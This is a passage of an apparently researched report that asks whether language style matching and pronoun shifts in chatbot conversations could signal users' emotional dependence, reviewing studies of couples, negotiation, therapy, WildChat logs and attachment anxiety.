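### When more matching is a bad sign

The engagement hypothesis predicts that people who are fighting will match too. *Language Style Matching in Romantic Partners Conflict and Support Interactions* (2017) tested this with 91 couples, who discussed either a source of stress in the relationship or one partner's personal problem. When the topic was the relationship, partners in couples with higher LSM felt less positive, thought the other person was less responsive, and behaved more critically and less caringly. When the topic was a personal problem, higher LSM went with more positive emotion and was unrelated to behaviour. The researchers suggest that matching may amplify the tone of a conversation, whether positive or negative.

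Matching can also hinder agreement. *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations* (Ireland and Henderson, 2014) analysed 64 pairs of students who had 20 minutes to settle four issues by instant message. According to Krakovsky, the partners were planning a business trip and had opposite goals; for example, one wanted to fly and the other to drive. Pairs with higher LSM were more socially engaged, paid less attention to the task and were more likely to end in deadlock.

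The questionnaires showed that the closest matchers did not particularly like each other, which counts against reviewers' suspicion that the matching pairs had simply got on well and wasted their time chatting. Matching predicted a more positive interaction only when it occurred early in the negotiation. A provider that averaged LSM over a whole conversation would miss this difference between early and late matching.

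In other negotiations, matching has been associated with success. Taylor and Thomas (2008), in *Linguistic style matching and negotiation outcome*, compared police negotiators and hostage takers in nine incidents and found more matching in those that ended peacefully. The sample is tiny, but the contrast with the students makes sense if the two sides in a hostage crisis must first get each other's attention. *The Cooperation Link* (2019) reports experiments that varied the task and the balance of power. Matching was associated with better outcomes when people with equal power cooperated and when people with unequal power competed. The same score could therefore be a good or bad sign depending on the context, which word counts don't capture.

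People can also match someone's style deliberately. In another online negotiation experiment, researchers told some participants to mimic their partner's words. These participants copied function words, such as pronouns and adverbs, as well as content, and the partners they mimicked reported more rapport. So although people rarely control their function words, a rise in matching may reflect a tactic.

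### Adapting to people with power

Matching also depends on which person needs the other more. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) measured turn-by-turn coordination in 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges from oral arguments at the US Supreme Court. Editors coordinated more with administrators, who have higher status, than with other editors. Lawyers coordinated more with the Justices than the Justices did with them.

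The researchers also studied dependence in a sense borrowed from sociology, where one person depends on another if they need something that the other can give or withhold. Lawyers depend most on the Justices who lean against them, because they have to win those votes. The lawyers did coordinate more with Justices who went on to vote against their side than with those who voted for it. They needed the votes to win a case, which is different from being emotionally dependent on the Justices.

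Still, this is probably the best theoretical argument for using style matching to detect dependence on a chatbot. If people adapt to those they need, someone who needs a chatbot for comfort should adapt to it. But the lawyers adapted to Justices who could refuse them. A companion app answers every message and is usually agreeable, so the user has little to gain by adapting. If so, a user might adapt more to a chatbot that keeps declining requests than to one they rely on every night.

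Personality also affected how much people coordinated in the Wikipedia data. Administrators coordinated more than ordinary editors, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted for people with power. But future administrators already coordinated more before their election, and they coordinated less after it. Candidates who lost coordinated more afterwards. A single score therefore reflects both a person's habits and their situation. The researchers could separate the two only because they had data from before and after a known event, and emotional dependence has no comparable event.

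The finding about status may also be partly an artefact. Litterer and colleagues note that it did not survive a control for message length.

### Therapists and clients

Psychotherapy is a closer parallel to emotional support from a chatbot than speed dating is, because one person seeks help and the other provides it. Therapists call their working relationship with a client the therapeutic alliance, and a stronger alliance predicts better results. If style matching measured the bond between two people, pairs with a stronger alliance should match more.

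The evidence for this is thin. In a 2015 study described in an article for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, Lord and colleagues compared the language of therapists and clients in neighbouring turns. Matching was significantly higher in sessions where human raters judged the therapist to be highly empathetic. But a good therapist may adopt the client's way of talking to show understanding, in which case the score reflects the therapist's skill more than the client's attachment.

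*Language style matching in psychotherapy* (Aafjes-van Doorn, Porcerelli and Müller-Frommeyer, 2020) calculated LSM for 140 sessions from seven long psychoanalytic treatments and, in a separate case study, compared it with observers' ratings of the alliance. The paper suggests that LSM may measure an implicit part of the relationship, different from the alliance that observers see. This is possible, but if LSM differs from the established measure, we need other evidence that it measures the alliance at all, and seven treatments and a case study can't provide much.

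Borelli, Sohn and colleagues (2019), in *Therapist–Client Language Matching*, studied seven mothers with a history of substance dependence over 12 sessions of therapy. LSM fell on average during the treatment. Mothers with more interpersonal problems matched less with their therapist in the early sessions, and lower early matching predicted more psychiatric distress at the end. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but the result suggests that a detector that treats high LSM as a sign of dependence could miss people with troubled relationships, who might seem most at risk of relying on a chatbot. Borelli and colleagues also cite research linking higher LSM between parents and children to more secure attachment in the child.

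Reviews have found little further evidence. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, a systematic review of how the therapeutic alliance breaks down and recovers, includes a study that used LSM to follow one client over seven sessions. Matching began to fall just before the relationship ran into trouble. This suggests that style can change before a problem becomes obvious, which might interest a provider, but the study linked a fall in matching to a weakening bond rather than to emotional dependence.

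### Why engagement is not dependence

These researchers measured liking, romantic interest, satisfaction, commitment, whether couples stayed together, agreement in negotiations, empathy and the therapeutic alliance. None of them measured emotional dependence, clinginess or harm caused by the relationship. Borelli and colleagues measured distress, but as an outcome of therapy, and more matching predicted less distress.

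Staying together is perhaps the outcome closest to dependence, but a couple counts as stable whether the partners are happy or one of them can't bear to leave. The commitment scale behind the 0.33 has a similar problem because it covers obligation, such as whether people would feel bad about a divorce because they had promised to stay. Even if both results were reliable, they would not show whether matching goes with a healthy relationship or an unhealthy one.

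Even if the engagement hypothesis is right, and LSM measures engagement well, LSM would not measure dependence. Engagement is how closely someone attends to a partner during a conversation. Whether reliance is unhealthy depends mostly on what happens outside the conversation, such as whether the person can stop, still sees friends, and sleeps enough. Similarly, a heart-rate monitor can measure exertion accurately without showing who exercises compulsively, because a compulsive runner and a keen one may have the same heart rate.

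In psychological testing, this is the difference between convergent and discriminant validity. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of other things. Studies of LSM have mostly tested convergent validity. A dependence detector needs discriminant validity, because it must separate dependent users from contented users who are just as absorbed. If LSM works as intended, the widower with his companion app should score high.

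Dependent users might not score high on style matching. A student who can't calm down until the chatbot answers may send the same short request for reassurance 20 times an evening and barely read the replies, which makes her highly dependent but not very engaged. A programmer who spends an hour arguing with the assistant about why its code keeps failing is more engaged, and could easily have the higher score if people match style when they are angry, as they did on the Watergate tapes.

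## Who adapts to whom when people talk with chatbots?

Chatbots adapt to users more than users adapt to them. Blevins measured turn-by-turn coordination in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users got free access in return for sharing their chats. The table compares the English scores with those from two collections of written conversations between people, DailyDialog (everyday dialogues for English learners) and support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. In the last column, the lower figure is for the helper and the higher one is for the person asking.

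| Word category | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's users | DailyDialog | Ubuntu chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.020–0.022 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.019–0.020 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.011–0.012 |

On average, users coordinated with ChatGPT about as much as the speakers in DailyDialog did with each other, and somewhat more than people trying to fix a computer together. Coordinating with a chatbot is therefore ordinary and isn't evidence of a bond. However, users coordinated unusually strongly on negations, which Blevins suggests may be a response to ChatGPT's own very high score in that category.

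ChatGPT coordinated more than its users in all eight languages that Blevins studied. Its average coordination score ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while the users' average ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. The Italian scores are probably inflated, because the Italian version of LIWC has only five of the nine categories and one of those five, quantifiers, scored 0.337 for ChatGPT.

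Some of the difference between ChatGPT's scores and its users' scores comes from the formula. Let c be how much more often a message and its reply both contain words from a category than they would by chance. The user's score is c divided by the share of assistant messages that contain the category, and the assistant's score is c divided by the share of user messages that do. Suppose 90% of assistant messages and 30% of user messages contain a negation. If c is the same in both directions, the assistant's score will be three times the user's because the assistant writes longer messages. Consistent with this, ChatGPT's lead is smallest for prepositions, which almost any message contains, and largest for negations, which are rare in short messages.

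The comparison with random partners doesn't have this bias, and it also shows the model adapting more. Chen and colleagues applied it to 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, a later model, and found that the model's messages were more similar to its real partner's than to a random user's by 0.068. For users, the difference was 0.037. (The figure of 0.068 appears in both papers by coincidence, since one measures probabilities and the other cosine similarity.)

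The model also adapts sooner. In GPT-4o's first reply, based only on the user's opening message, the difference was 0.171. It then fell to about 0.068 and showed no trend over the next ten turns. The users' difference grew by about 0.004 per turn over the same period, which implies a rise from roughly 0.02 to 0.054.

Models converge even when no person is involved. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 GPT-4o agents different styles of speaking and had them discuss what makes a good day. The agents' sentence structures became more alike as they talked, so a convergence score can rise without a speaker who has feelings. Across 506 conversations between one pair of agents, the similarity kept growing throughout, with the largest change at the beginning.

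Emotional tone shows a similar asymmetry. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), a study of people writing stories with a model, the model followed the user's shifts in tone on 58.9% of turns, and the user followed the model's shifts on 49.2%.

### Users' slow convergence in "I" and "you"

Users' growing adaptation to the chatbot is the result most relevant to detecting dependence. Chen and colleagues found it in only two of their ten word categories, first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me") and second-person pronouns ("you"). Users moved towards GPT-4o's pattern of few "I" words and a moderate number of "you" words. The effects over the ten turns were small, at 0.14 standard deviations for "I" words and 0.22 for "you" words. Articles, prepositions, conjunctions and the other categories showed no reliable growth.

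This selectivity counts against the simplest version of the priming explanation. If users converged only because they had been reading the chatbot's prose, they should pick up its articles and prepositions too. Chen and colleagues think the pronouns may reflect how users present themselves, or a growing engagement with the chatbot as a partner. They also accept that priming might be stronger for socially important words. Part of the "I" result may be unrelated to chatbots, since "I" words also decline during telephone calls between strangers.

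The user's messages became more similar to the chatbot's over time in only 50.2% of the conversations. The average slope of similarity over time was still reliably above zero, but a provider that flagged every conversation with rising similarity would flag half of them.

The growth also depends on what people are doing. It was absent in 465 conversations about coding and strongest, at 0.008 per turn, in 626 conversations that fitted none of the researchers' topics. These were a mixture of translation, brainstorming, casual chat and role play. The 22 conversations in which people asked for advice, perhaps the closest to emotional support, also showed no growth, but such a small sample is very weak evidence either way.

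Much of the growth may occur near the start of a conversation. When Chen and colleagues left out the first of the ten turns, the estimate fell from 0.004 to 0.002 and was no longer significant. They attribute this to reduced statistical power, but losing one turn in ten shouldn't halve an effect that builds up steadily. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) had earlier found that users' "you" words increase mostly between the first and second messages, as people switch from giving an instruction to addressing the chatbot. Chen and colleagues' analysis starts with the second message, so it misses most of that jump, but a weaker shift could continue for another turn or two. Someone who types "recipe for lentil soup" and then asks "can you make it less spicy?" has become more conversational but probably not more attached to the chatbot.

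### Do the two WildChat studies conflict?

Blevins found no consistent change in coordination over a conversation. The analysis included 32 tests for a trend, covering both speakers in eight languages and both function words and nouns. Ten were significant, but only five were at a stricter threshold. The direction also varied. In Russian, for example, both sides coordinated more on function words as the conversation went on, while in Portuguese both coordinated less. English function words showed no trend.

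These results don't contradict the growth that Chen and colleagues report, because users can become more similar to the chatbot while coordinating at a steady rate. Blevins could also have missed the change because LIWC's category of personal pronouns includes both "I" and "you", and Blevins recorded only whether a message contained any word from the category. "I need a recipe" and "can you suggest a recipe?" count as the same by this measure, but Chen and colleagues found that users moved from one kind of phrasing to the other.

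The samples also differed. Blevins used conversations of two to ten exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Chen and colleagues used conversations of at least five exchanges with GPT-4o. When Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on 499 conversations with GPT-3.5, the growth was again 0.004 per turn but not significant (p = 0.109). The two papers together suggest that users converge a little on a few words, and that this is hard to detect without looking for those specific words.

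The papers disagree more about what is normal between people. Blevins found positive coordination in both human collections. Chen and colleagues found that strangers on the telephone were less similar to their actual partner than to a random one, by 0.031, and tended to become less similar as they talked. One explanation is that callers take different roles, with one telling a story while the other listens. But Kandra and colleagues found that callers in the same collection converged in sentence structure. The human benchmark therefore depends on the medium and on what the researchers count, so a provider could not use any of these figures as a threshold for when a user is too close to a chatbot.

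### When users don't adapt

Log studies can't show how users would have written to a chatbot with a different style. To test this, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 312 people in *Mind the Style* to a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which gave directions to an embassy on a map. The friendly version was warm and encouraging, and the direct version kept to the task. People had up to eight minutes to find the building.

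If users adapt to a chatbot's style, the two groups should have written differently. Their messages did not differ in length, and the researchers found no clear evidence that either group had moved towards its chatbot's overall style or its positive vocabulary. The task was short and narrow, so these results don't rule out adaptation in long personal conversations.

Some individual categories did show a relationship. People who received more personal pronouns from the chatbot also tended to use more (a rank correlation of 0.31), and the correlation for numbers was 0.39. For conjunctions it was −0.23, so people whose chatbot used more of them tended to use fewer. These correlations do not show who adapted, because the chatbot wrote its replies in response to the user. Someone who kept writing "I'm lost, where do I go?" may have led the chatbot to use more pronouns.

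The experiment also allows a rare comparison between matching and how much people liked the conversation. Users of the friendly chatbot were more satisfied, by about six points on a scale from 19 to 133. Yet the correlation for personal pronouns was 0.46 with the direct chatbot and not reliable with the friendly one. One would expect the opposite if matching were a sign of rapport. The comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that matching scores could be higher for a chatbot that people like less.

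The largest sample, from outside WildChat, is in *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference abstract covering 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. Users and chatbots converged in meaning, expressing increasingly similar ideas, in about 77% of conversations, but their language diverged in about 57%. When they accommodated each other, the AI led. Convergence varied with topic, language, location, and users' habits, such as writing longer sentences or using emoji.

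### Why LSM in a chat log mostly measures the model

LSM gives a user and a chatbot one shared score. Since the model adapts more, and immediately, a high score in a chat log mostly reflects the model's behaviour. This is clearest in the first exchange, when the model adapts most strongly and the user can't yet have adapted to it in that conversation because they haven't read any of its replies. Someone who asks a single question and leaves can have a high LSM without changing their style.

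Memory could make this worse. Chen and colleagues note that stored memories or custom instructions may have amplified GPT-4o's adaptation in its first reply, although they could not check this. A companion app that stores a widower's earlier conversations could begin each new one already adapted to him. His weekly LSM would then rise as the app stored more about him, even if his own writing never changed.

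Some models adapt more strongly than others. Blevins and colleagues tested 16 versions of Gemma and Llama, two families of openly available models, with one billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model read at least five turns of a conversation between two people and then wrote one speaker's next turns. The researchers used the LSM formula to compare each new turn with the message before it. In 44 of 48 combinations of a model and a collection of dialogues, the model's turns matched the preceding message significantly better, on average, than a random message did.

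Style matching varied among the 16 models mainly with their training. Versions that had only learned to predict text generally matched more than versions further trained to follow instructions, and the instruction-trained Gemma models matched least. One reason is that the largest of these Gemma models added conjunctions more often than people did, making its style less like theirs. Larger models matched slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not significant. A company that retrains its assistant or replaces it with a cheaper model could therefore change how closely the assistant matches its users, even if their messages stay the same.

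A low rate of function words can also look like adaptation. The largest Llama model without instruction training used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous message contained one. It still appeared to match people's quantifiers very closely, because most of the human messages had none either and the formula treats two zeros as a perfect match.

To see how much an update could matter, take the user and assistant from the worked example of LSM. The user's writing stays the same, but a new version of the assistant writes more informally:

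| Category | User | Assistant before | Assistant after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 12% | 8% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Articles | 4% | 7% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Negations | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average | | | | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The score has risen from fairly low to above 0.85, the usual benchmark for high matching. If everyone gets the update on the same day, every user's score can change overnight, even if the users write exactly as they did before. Scores might fall for users with a formal style. A provider that didn't allow for the update could wrongly conclude that thousands of people had become attached to the assistant in a day.

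Comparing each user with random partners from the same version of the assistant removes most of this problem, but an update can also change how people write. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat sessions and found that users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting again with how they phrased requests. So a user's style may shift after an update because they are finding out what the new model can do.

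### Other reasons for users to sound like a chatbot

Even when users do adapt to the chatbot, the cause can be something other than a bond, most obviously the topic. Chen and colleagues found a user-side difference of 0.055 in conversations about coding, compared with 0.018 in the miscellaneous group that included casual chat and role play. They did not match the random partners by topic, so a programmer asking about a database resembled an assistant explaining databases more than an assistant writing a poem. By this measure, the programmer would look closer to the chatbot than the widower does.

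Pasted text can also look like adaptation, and comparing against random partners doesn't correct for it. A draft that a student pastes back will resemble the assistant's last message far more than a random reply to someone else would, so the comparison counts it as adaptation.

People also learn how to write requests. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later messages were more fragmentary and less polite, and left more for the system to infer. The share that did not explicitly name the requested action rose by 14.9 percentage points. Someone who used to write "could you please translate this song for me?" and now writes "translate song" has dropped the pronouns. This makes their writing less like the chatbot's full sentences, so it could hide convergence as easily as imitate it. But the two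 samples come from different people, so they don't show that anyone changed their habits.

Zhu and colleagues followed individual users and found that habits form quickly. They separated the task in each opening request from the wording around it, such as "can you" or "I need". Within about five sessions, users had settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests, although they kept bringing new tasks. Those who used "I" in their first five sessions used it in 23% of later requests, compared with 4% for everyone else. The figures for "you" were similar, at 26% and 4%. Much of this must reflect differences between people that existed before they tried a chatbot. Because the habits are in place by the second month, monitoring would have to take a user's baseline from the first few conversations.

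The same study provides indirect evidence against strong convergence. If all users were drifting towards ChatGPT's style, they should also be growing more like each other. Zhu and colleagues found that each person's requests became more consistent, but different people's requests remained as far apart as before. They measured overall phrasing rather than function words, so they could have missed a small common shift in pronouns.

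### The spread of chatbot vocabulary

Someone may also sound like a chatbot because the people around them do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research on words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous". After ChatGPT's release, these words abruptly became more common in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. An analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts implied that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. The overuse seems to come from the stage of training where developers adjust a model to human ratings, so another round of training could change which words spread.

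Written text is poor evidence that people's own language has changed, because a language model may have written it. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) therefore used 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts. They compared episodes from before and after 2022, taking equal numbers from each podcast. Use of twenty words associated with AI rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which was not significant.

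Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common, and the rise in "delve" was not significant on its own. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether exposure to AI caused these changes. Some of the words may already have been becoming more popular, and guests on technology podcasts probably use chatbots more than most people.

These are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, which LSM doesn't count. But if sentence patterns spread in the same way, function word use could change too, and a new user might resemble a chatbot before their first conversation with one. In the comparison with random partners, this would raise the user's similarity to all assistants and leave the difference between the real and random partner about the same. Ordinary LSM doesn't include this comparison, so a rise of a few hundredths over two years could reflect what a user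 had been reading and listening to elsewhere.

### Newer models and longer use

The evidence on convergence comes mostly from old models and single conversations. The WildChat studies cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024. Derner and colleagues used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed only the part before September 2024, because later months contain many automated requests that repeat the same template.

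It is also hard to follow a person over time in WildChat. After Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that several people probably shared, about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million internet addresses remained, an average of 1.4 per address. One person may appear under several addresses, and people in the same household may share one. WildChat's users are also unusual. Their tasks most closely resembled those of the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and even occasional WildChat users did a lot of programming.

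Hicke and Tomlinson's main data are better suited to studying change, because Microsoft identified people by their accounts and browser cookies. The researchers followed 11,905 Copilot users for up to six months in 2024, across more than 800,000 conversations. They measured sentence length, as a rough indicator of complexity, but not style matching. Individual users' sentences became only 6 to 10% longer over time. Sentence length across the whole user population changed about three times as much, mainly because people who joined later wrote differently from the start.

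A provider that tracked the average matching score of all its users could mistake the arrival of new users for a change in existing ones. If heavy users matched the chatbot more closely than light users, that wouldn't show that heavy use had changed their style either. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the differences between these groups were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals, and that they were present from people's earliest conversations.

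Stable averages don't rule out large changes in a few people. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that users may have changed in different directions, so that the changes cancelled out. If one user in a hundred became dependent and began to write very differently, the average would hardly change.

The newer ShareChat collection, from which Šekrst and Karlić took their messages, has 142,808 conversations with five chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, up to October 2025. Users chose to make these conversations public, so the collection probably contains few private ones in which someone looks for comfort. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for tests of whether people adjust to chatbots over time as they do to other people, and whether this creates risks. Such tests would need months of conversations from the same users, preferably on companion apps, and repeated measurements of their dependence.

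## What can shifts in pronouns show?

A pronoun shift is a change over time in how often a user writes "I", "we" or "you". It is simpler than a matching score because it uses only the user's messages. An update that makes the assistant chattier affects the user's pronoun rate only if it changes how the user writes. Pronouns are also the only function words in which Chen and colleagues found users growing more like GPT-4o. But a shift can have several causes, which differ by pronoun.

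### "I" words and distress

People who are depressed tend to say "I", "me" and "my" slightly more often, perhaps because low mood makes them focus on themselves. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, pooled 21 correlations covering 3,758 people and found an average of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). Published and unpublished results were similar, so publication bias probably doesn't explain the link. But a correlation of 0.13 means that depression and the use of these pronouns share less than 2% of their variance.

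*Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) combined data on 4,754 people from six labs and found a correlation of 0.10 between depression and the use of "I" words. The link appeared when people talked about personal matters or their passing thoughts, but not in impersonal contexts. It shrank substantially when the researchers controlled for negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel bad. The link between "I" words and negative emotionality did not shrink in the same way when they controlled for depression. "I" words therefore seem to reflect proneness to distress in general. *Notes from the Underground* (2024), a later synthesis, fits this reading, with correlations of 0.10 for depression, 0.14 for rumination and 0.15 for neuroticism.

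Comparing patients with healthy people gives a somewhat stronger result. In *Linguistic features in depression*, another meta-analysis, patients used "I" words more than healthy people by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If the rates are normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient would use "I" more than a randomly chosen healthy person about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

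The link also depends on what people are talking about. *Me, myself, and I* reports that among people without depression, use of "I" words correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.58 when they recalled a negative memory. For positive memories, the correlation was 0.24 and not significant. Among patients with depression, it was −0.03 even for negative memories. The groups were small, but if the same holds in chats, a provider could learn little from the count about how severe its most distressed users' symptoms are.

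Typed counselling is somewhat like a chatbot conversation. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that children and adolescents who used more "I" words were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms. Girls also used more "I" words than boys did, so a single threshold for these words would flag girls more often. "We" words were the rarest category in the analysis and did not predict symptoms.

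None of these studies measured dependence on a chatbot. The widower will use "I" more when he writes about his grief, and so might a programmer who mentions a bad week at work. Distress may lead people to rely on a chatbot, but a count of "I" words can't distinguish those who come to rely on it from those who only mention their troubles.

### Attachment anxiety in ChatGPT histories

In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting emotional trait in people's real chats. They surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks, and asked them to export their conversation histories. The 105 histories that were long enough and mostly in English covered between three months and three years.

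To leave out pasted essays and code, the researchers analysed only messages of fewer than 20 words. This left 19,930 messages, or about 190 per person. (The paper gives their average length as 19.4 words, which is impossible if they all had fewer than 20, so one of the two figures must be wrong or describe something else.)

The survey measured attachment anxiety with six statements about romantic partners, such as "My desire to be very close sometimes scares people away". Wang and colleagues then calculated each person's average rate for 46 LIWC categories and correlated the rates with the survey scores. With so many tests, some correlations will look significant by chance, so they applied a statistical correction. Seven categories survived it, including the first four in this table:

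| Word category | Correlation with attachment anxiety | Survived correction |
|---|---|---|
| Affect words ("love", "hurt") | 0.31 | Yes |
| Affiliation words ("our", "help") | 0.30 | Yes |
| "I" words | 0.28 | Yes |
| Future focus ("will", "going to") | 0.28 | Yes |
| "We" words | 0.23 | No |
| "You" words | 0.22 | No |

Anxious users did not write more messages or words overall, and the result for "I" words held when the researchers controlled for the number of messages. Attachment avoidance, a tendency to be uncomfortable with closeness, was not reliably related to any category.

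A correlation of 0.28 is large for this kind of research, but it explains only about 8% of the variance (0.28² = 0.078). With 105 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.45, so the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. If the true correlation is 0.28 and both measures follow a normal distribution, about 37% of the quarter of users with the most "I" words would also be in the top quarter for attachment anxiety, compared with 25% by chance. Wang and colleagues claim only group-level associations, and the correlation is too weak to use for classifying individuals.

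The researchers also read 100 messages from ten highly anxious users and 100 from ten highly avoidant ones. Of the anxious users' messages, 59% asked for homework or technical help and 15% for information. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may reveal their attachment style even in routine requests through how they write, which they can't redact as they could a name.

This may be so, but the word counts combined routine and personal messages, and the personal ones could account for the whole correlation. In the samples, 13% of the anxious users' messages were self-expression, such as "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it", compared with 7% of the avoidant users' messages. Suppose all messages are equally long, and "I" words make up 15% of the words in self-expression messages and 3% in all others. "I" words would then make up 4.6% of the anxious users' words and 3.8% of the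 avoidant users' words, even if both groups asked for homework help in the same way.

*Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* reports no link in impersonal contexts, which supports the same conclusion. Researchers could test this by repeating the analysis on the homework requests alone. If the correlation disappeared, a content classifier would be a more direct way to find the same users.

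The study also measured attachment, which is a trait, rather than dependence. Users with higher attachment anxiety reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT (r = 0.40), which covered feeling understood by it, feeling relief after discussing personal matters, and finding it easier than people to share struggles with. But the only question about dependence was whether they worried about relying on ChatGPT too heavily for tasks, and attachment anxiety did not significantly predict the answer. Wang and colleagues compared word use only with the attachment scores, so the study doesn't show whether people who say "I" more are more engaged or more worried. They also averaged each person's word use over their whole history, so the study can't show whether anyone's pronoun use changed over time.

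### Why the two "I" signals conflict

Anxiously attached users write "I" more often, while users whose style converges on GPT-4o's write it less often, because the model rarely uses "I". These shifts can cancel out if a provider treats both as warnings and adds them together.

For a single word category, Chen and colleagues define similarity as 1 − |u − a|, where u is the user's rate and a is the assistant's. As long as the user says "I" more than the assistant does, this equals 1 − u + a. If the provider adds the user's own rate as a sign of distress, the total is

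u + (1 − u + a) = 1 + a

The user's rate cancels out, so the score depends only on how often the assistant says "I". Suppose the assistant's rate is 2% and a student's rises from 8% to 10% during a bad month. Her distress signal rises by 0.02, her similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.92, and her score stays at 1.02. Unequal weights would prevent this exact cancellation, but if similarity had the larger weight, her score would fall as she became more distressed.

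The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared people's averages, whereas Chen and colleagues followed changes over ten turns of a conversation. For example, an anxious student's use of "I" words might fall from 10% to 9% during a conversation, and a programmer's from 4% to 3%. The student has the higher average, although both use "I" less as they go on. A provider could therefore track the average and the trend within conversations separately, but would still need to know whether either predicts dependence.

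The decline in "I" words within conversations may have little to do with chatbots. The users' rate of "I" words fell by about 0.06 percentage points per turn with GPT-4o, compared with about 0.10 points between strangers on the telephone. Chen and colleagues attribute both declines to ordinary warming up, in which people refer to themselves less as a conversation develops.

When only one speaker warms up, the change can look like convergence. If a user's pronoun rate falls from 8% to 7% while the assistant's stays at 2%, the gap narrows from six points to five, even if the user would have changed the same way with anyone. Two callers whose rates both fall from 8% to 7% are no more alike than before.

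This explanation is incomplete. GPT-4o rarely uses "I" in other conversations either, so users who merely warmed up should have become more similar to the random partners too. Chen and colleagues' measure of convergence counts only the extra similarity to the real partner. That extra similarity might be adaptation, but it is small.

### "We" in couples and before break-ups

In couples, saying "we" is usually a good sign. *Meta-analytic evidence that we-talk predicts relationship and personal functioning in romantic couples* (Karan, Rosenthal and Robbins, 2019) combined 30 studies and treated "we-talk" as a possible sign of interdependence. People who said "we" more, or whose partners did, generally had better relationships and better health, although some findings went the other way. In a UC Riverside announcement (2018), Robbins suggests that the effect probably runs in both directions.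 Saying "we" may encourage partners to think of themselves as a unit, and happy couples may say it more.

A provider that treated a rise in "we" as a warning would be reversing this result. The reversal could be justified, since interdependence requires two people who rely on each other, and a chatbot doesn't rely on the user for comfort. But research on couples provides no evidence for the reversal.

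The meaning of "we" also varies with the setting. *Does it matter whether we or I talk about us?* notes that earlier research did not distinguish between the contexts in which partners use the word, such as an argument or a private thought. In *Examining the Effects of Couples' Real-Time Stress and Coping Processes*, the more one partner said "we", the better the other rated the conversation, but people said "we" less when their partner talked more about stress in general terms. A drop in "we" might therefore mean only that the couple had something stressful to discuss.

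Research on break-ups offers some of the best support for using writing style as an early warning. In *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*, Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021) report that the language in people's Reddit posts changed subtly in the months and weeks before a break-up, well before they had consciously decided to end the relationship. People's language might likewise change before they know they are becoming dependent on a chatbot.

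*Use of pronouns may show signs of an impeding breakup* (UT Austin, 2021) also reports similar patterns in people going through a divorce and, more weakly, in those facing upheavals unrelated to a relationship, so the change was not specific to break-ups. The people studied wrote to other Reddit users rather than to the partner they were about to leave. If a student's relationship with her boyfriend is failing, her messages to a chatbot could therefore show the same shift, even if her attachment to the chatbot hasn't changed.

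### "We" in messages to a chatbot

When someone writes "we" to a chatbot, the word may not include the chatbot at all. LIWC would count one "we" word in each of these invented messages:

| Message | Who "we" refers to |
|---|---|
| "Shall we watch the sunset again tonight?" | The user and a companion, as a couple |
| "Should we sort this table by date?" | The user and an assistant, working on a task |
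| "We ride for the castle at dawn." | Characters in a role-play |
| "We haven't spoken since the funeral." | The user and a brother |
| "We all get lonely sometimes." | People in general |

Only the first message suggests a bond with the chatbot, and it could be part of a story. The fourth is about a human relationship, which might be troubled, but a user who often writes "we" about friends and family is probably less isolated than one who never does. *Head versus heart*, an analysis of 3.4 million Facebook posts by 2,986 people, found that less lonely users used "we" more. A rise in "we" could therefore mean that a user is becoming closer to the chatbot or seeing more of other people.

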